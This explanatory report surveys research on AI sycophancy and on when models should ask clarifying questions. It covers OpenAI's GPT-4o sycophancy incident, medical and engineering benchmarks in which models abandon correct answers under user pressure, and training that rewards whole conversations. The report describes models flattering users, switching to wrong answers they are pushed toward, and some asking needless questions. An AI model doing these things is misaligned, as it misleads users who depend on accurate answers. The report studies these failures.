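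The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback. It said, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

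The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it's unclear from this case how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. But the case does show that asking users whether they like a model is a poor test for sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. After the case, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as hallucination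 and unreliability, even when users respond well.

### Suggesting wrong answers one at a time

A user can mislead a model without insisting on anything. For example, someone worried about a symptom may suggest one illness, then another. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with multiple-choice questions from three medical benchmarks: US licensing exams (MedQA), Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA) and difficult published cases (JAMA). The study tested 17 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2.

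The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, the next message offered another wrong answer and asked whether to keep its answer or switch. It got credit only if it kept the right answer against every wrong one. A single switch was enough to fail, so small error rates compound here too.

On average, accuracy was 14 to 17 points lower than when the models saw all the options at once. GPT-5.2 lost only 1 to 3 points, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 17 to 29.

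In a second test, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model had to choose "None of the above" and keep to it. On average, the models did this until the end in only 20% to 25% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did in 49% to 70%. Guo and colleagues report average losses of up to 30% in accuracy and abstention. The published baseline for abstention repeats the accuracy figures for every model, apparently by mistake, which makes the size of the drop in abstention doubtful but doesn't affect the final rates.

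A third test measured what happened after a model had correctly chosen "None of the above" and the user then suggested either another wrong answer or the right one:

| Share of suggestions adopted | Wrong, MedQA | Right, MedQA | Wrong, JAMA | Right, JAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 93% | 20% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 92% | 53% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49% | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Average of 17 models | 36% | 66% | 48% | 71% |

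Guo and colleagues define "blind switching" as adopting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 did this, but GPT-5.2 and the average model did not. The Qwen models switched about half the time, regardless of size or benchmark. On the JAMA cases, they kept the right answer to the end about 13% of the time, which is the chance of three coin tosses all landing heads. They may have mishandled the task format rather than deferred to the user.

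Most of the other models distinguished between good and bad suggestions, although the two smallest, with about 1 billion parameters each, hardly did. Many models also adopted far too many bad suggestions. All the models had to answer without reasoning first.

### When is changing the answer right?

A useful test has to measure whether models accept valid corrections as well as whether they abandon right answers. If it counted only abandoned right answers, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would ignore a traveller who correctly objected, "That page is out of date." Some tests combine the two kinds of change. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval, a widely used benchmark, for including changes from wrong to right in its overall sycophancy rate, although SycEval also reports the two kinds separately.

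Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines both effects in one formula. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that the model abandons when challenged, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Lee challenged small open models with the same "Are you sure?" message that Sharma and colleagues had used, and varied how much they could write before answering again. Qwen3-4B, which got about 66% of the questions right at first, gave these results:

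| Length limit for the reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The model abandoned somewhat more right answers when it had room to reason, but it also corrected many more wrong ones. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make challenging the model's answers look harmful when it would have helped.

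Under this formula, a challenge raises accuracy only if a is below the break-even point c / (c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. If the airline's assistant started at 95% and had the same values of k and c, challenging every answer would lower its accuracy by 10.8 points. This assumes that users challenge right and wrong answers equally often. Travellers who know something about the policy may object more often to wrong answers, which would make their challenges more useful.

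Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models which resist users also tend to resist good evidence. They gave four recent models questions along with a suggested answer. Half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. The table compares two of the models:

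| Share of suggestions adopted | From the user | From a source described as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected most suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools, while Sonnet 5 accepted almost all of them. System prompts meant to reduce sycophancy made the models less willing to accept either kind of suggestion. An instruction such as "Don't let customers change your mind" could therefore make the airline's assistant less willing to accept a valid correction.

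Shapira and colleagues argue that models mainly give a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence, and that seeking approval matters less than researchers have assumed. Telling models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they followed the user's false claim. When the user and a more credible source suggested different wrong answers, models usually followed the source. But a user's report of a lookup result influenced most models almost as much as the lookup itself. A traveller who writes "Your website says 30 days" might therefore persuade the assistant without showing the page. The assistant should search for the page and check whether it is current.

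### How well do current models resist pressure?

Current models differ greatly in how often they reject correct work when a user says it is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct student solutions to engineering problems. The student insisted that the work was wrong, said that the professor and the answer key had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. The models rejected the student's correct solution in 1.6% to 50% of cases, depending on the model, counting only problems that the model had solved correctly itself.

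When a student neutrally asked whether flawed work was correct, every model found at least 90% of the errors. The best models also defended correct work, so a model can resist pressure and still find mistakes. But the study didn't include neutral questions about correct work, so some of the rejections of correct work may reflect a general tendency to find fault. It also didn't test how models respond when a student insists that flawed work is right.

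Older sycophancy tests no longer distinguish between the leading models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested several recent models on questions based on Sharma and colleagues' work and found 0% sycophancy in 22 of the 24 results. The sample was small, and the paper concludes that the test has become too easy.

Personal information can make sycophancy worse. OpenAI had noticed that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes had this effect, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured it in 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even if that person was not the current user. A long analytical text lowered it slightly. The traveller's flight date is necessary for the airline's assistant to answer correctly, but a description of their character is of little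 use.

### How seldom do models ask?

Besides the problem of giving way when a user is wrong, models face a different problem when the user hasn't said enough. Clark and Brennan described how people in this situation build common ground by asking and confirming. An assistant that doesn't ask or confirm can only guess what the user means.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people in emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. They took 100 real conversations of each kind and had GPT-3.5 write what the supporter, teacher or persuader would say next at each point. GPT-4 then classified the messages. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of three acts that build common ground. These are the results for emotional support:

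| Share of messages | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question ("Are you happy about the new position?") | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Acknowledgement ("I understand") | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Clarifying question ("Do you mean…?") | 3.1% | 0% |

People don't ask many clarifying questions either. They did so in fewer than 4% of messages in all three settings, so the skill is largely knowing when to ask. GPT-3.5 also timed its questions poorly. It asked few, and seldom where a person had asked one.

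Preference training seems to make the timing worse. Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on sample answers and then on preferences. The first stage had no clear effect, but the model's use of all three acts matched people's less and less as preference training went on. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. In a set of Llama models trained on real human feedback, preference training also made the acts 7% to 12% less frequent, depending on the method.

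Models probably seldom ask questions because raters never see what a question leads to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters usually see the conversation so far and rank possible next replies. A question can look unhelpful next to a complete answer.

Telling a model to ask more questions is not enough. When Shaikh and colleagues added this instruction to the prompt, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, 1.5 times as often as people did. But clarifying questions rose only to about 1%, and their timing matched people's no better than chance. Similarly, telling GPT-4o that it could ask questions barely improved its scores when users revealed a request piece by piece.

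### One question to the traveller

Suppose a traveller asks, "Can I get the bereavement discount?" and 70% of people who ask this haven't flown yet. The assistant could assume that this traveller hasn't flown yet either, or it could ask.

| First reply | Not yet flown (70%) | Already flown (30%) | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Here is the application form." | Right | Wrong | 70% |
| "Have you already flown?" | Right, one message later | Right, one message later | 100% |

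When the assistant asks whether the traveller has already taken the trip, the traveller answers "Yes, two weeks ago". The assistant can then explain that the airline doesn't accept claims after travel, which saves the traveller from filling in a form that the airline would reject.

A rater who sees only the first replies may well prefer the form to the question. Suppose instead that the rater scores the conversation at its end, giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 0.1 points for the extra exchange. The form would then earn 0.7 points on average and the question 0.9, so training would favour the question.

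### Rating a reply by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues trained small models this way, using real Google queries. Many of these had several possible answers, because a word such as "football" means different sports to different people. A simulated user with one meaning in mind answered the model's clarifying question, then checked whether the final answer was the one they wanted. If a direct answer satisfied as many users as a question did, the direct answer was preferred, which discouraged needless questions.

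These results are for Llama 3 8B. A system's F1 score rises when it gives the answers that users expected and falls when it gives others.

| Training | Model's messages per query | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 2 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of the final answer | 2 | 36.5 |
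| Chooses whether to ask, trained on ratings of the final answer | 1.57 | 29.1 |

Ratings of the final answer helped this model ask better questions, but ratings of single replies did not. The gains are probably overstated, because the simulated users knew the answer they were supposed to find. The researchers removed replies that gave it away outright, but other hints may have remained. Such hints could explain why asking questions also helped with queries that had only one meaning.

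Deciding when to ask proved harder. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask agreed with people about which queries were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations with multi-turn reinforcement learning. Their method scores each possible reply in four steps:

1. The model writes a reply.
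2. Another language model plays the user and continues the conversation with it for a few turns.
3. Software scores the whole conversation.
4. The average score over several such continuations becomes the reward for the first reply.

The score in the third step is

task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + rating of the interaction

The middle term penalises long conversations by up to 1 point, and the constant λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The last term is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. A good question adds a few tokens but can offset them by making the final answer right and avoiding a round of corrections.

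Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it with simulated users:

| | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The trained model solved more problems, and did so in shorter conversations. Models trained with rewards for the immediate reply did less well, even when those rewards included length and engagement. This supports the view that rating single replies causes part of the problem. However, the models were small and had low scores, and simulated users tend to be more cooperative than real ones.

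### When is a question worth the user's time?

Wu and colleagues tested whether questions frustrate people who want answers and slow them down. Each of 201 people wrote a document with the help of one of the three versions. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the untrained one and finished 10.4% faster. They also finished 15.6% faster than people whose model had only been told to ask questions, which implies that the instruction alone made the work about 6% slower than using the untrained model without it. One participant complained that the model with the instruction "asked me the same questions over and over".

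Questions can save or waste time, depending on which ones the model asks. A question is more likely to save time overall when a user is writing a document, which takes many exchanges, than when a traveller wants to know one rule.

The trained model also asked too often. On a separate test of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. It also asked for clarification on more of the ambiguous ones, 53% compared with 15%. If asking about a clear question is as bad as failing to ask about an ambiguous one, the trained model makes fewer mistakes than GPT-4o only if more than 38% of users' questions are ambiguous.

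The two mistakes are seldom equally bad. If p is the chance that the assistant's best guess about the user's meaning is right, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of asking, a question that settles the matter is worth asking when

(1 − p) × L > c

In the traveller's case, the penalty was 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a question, so asking is better if p, the probability that a direct answer is right, is below 90%, and clearly better at 70%. If 95% of travellers who ask about the discount hadn't flown yet, a direct answer would be better, unless a mistake would cost the traveller hundreds of dollars. If the assistant only had to say where to find the policy page, it would have no reason to ask, because the flight date wouldn't change the answer.

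Instead of guessing or asking, the assistant can sometimes cover each possibility in one answer. "Yes, if you apply before you fly. We don't accept claims after travel" answers both travellers. This works when there are only two or three possibilities and each needs a sentence. A question is better when there are many possibilities, or when the assistant is about to act on the answer, for example by submitting a claim. If the booking system already holds the flight date, the assistant should look it up.
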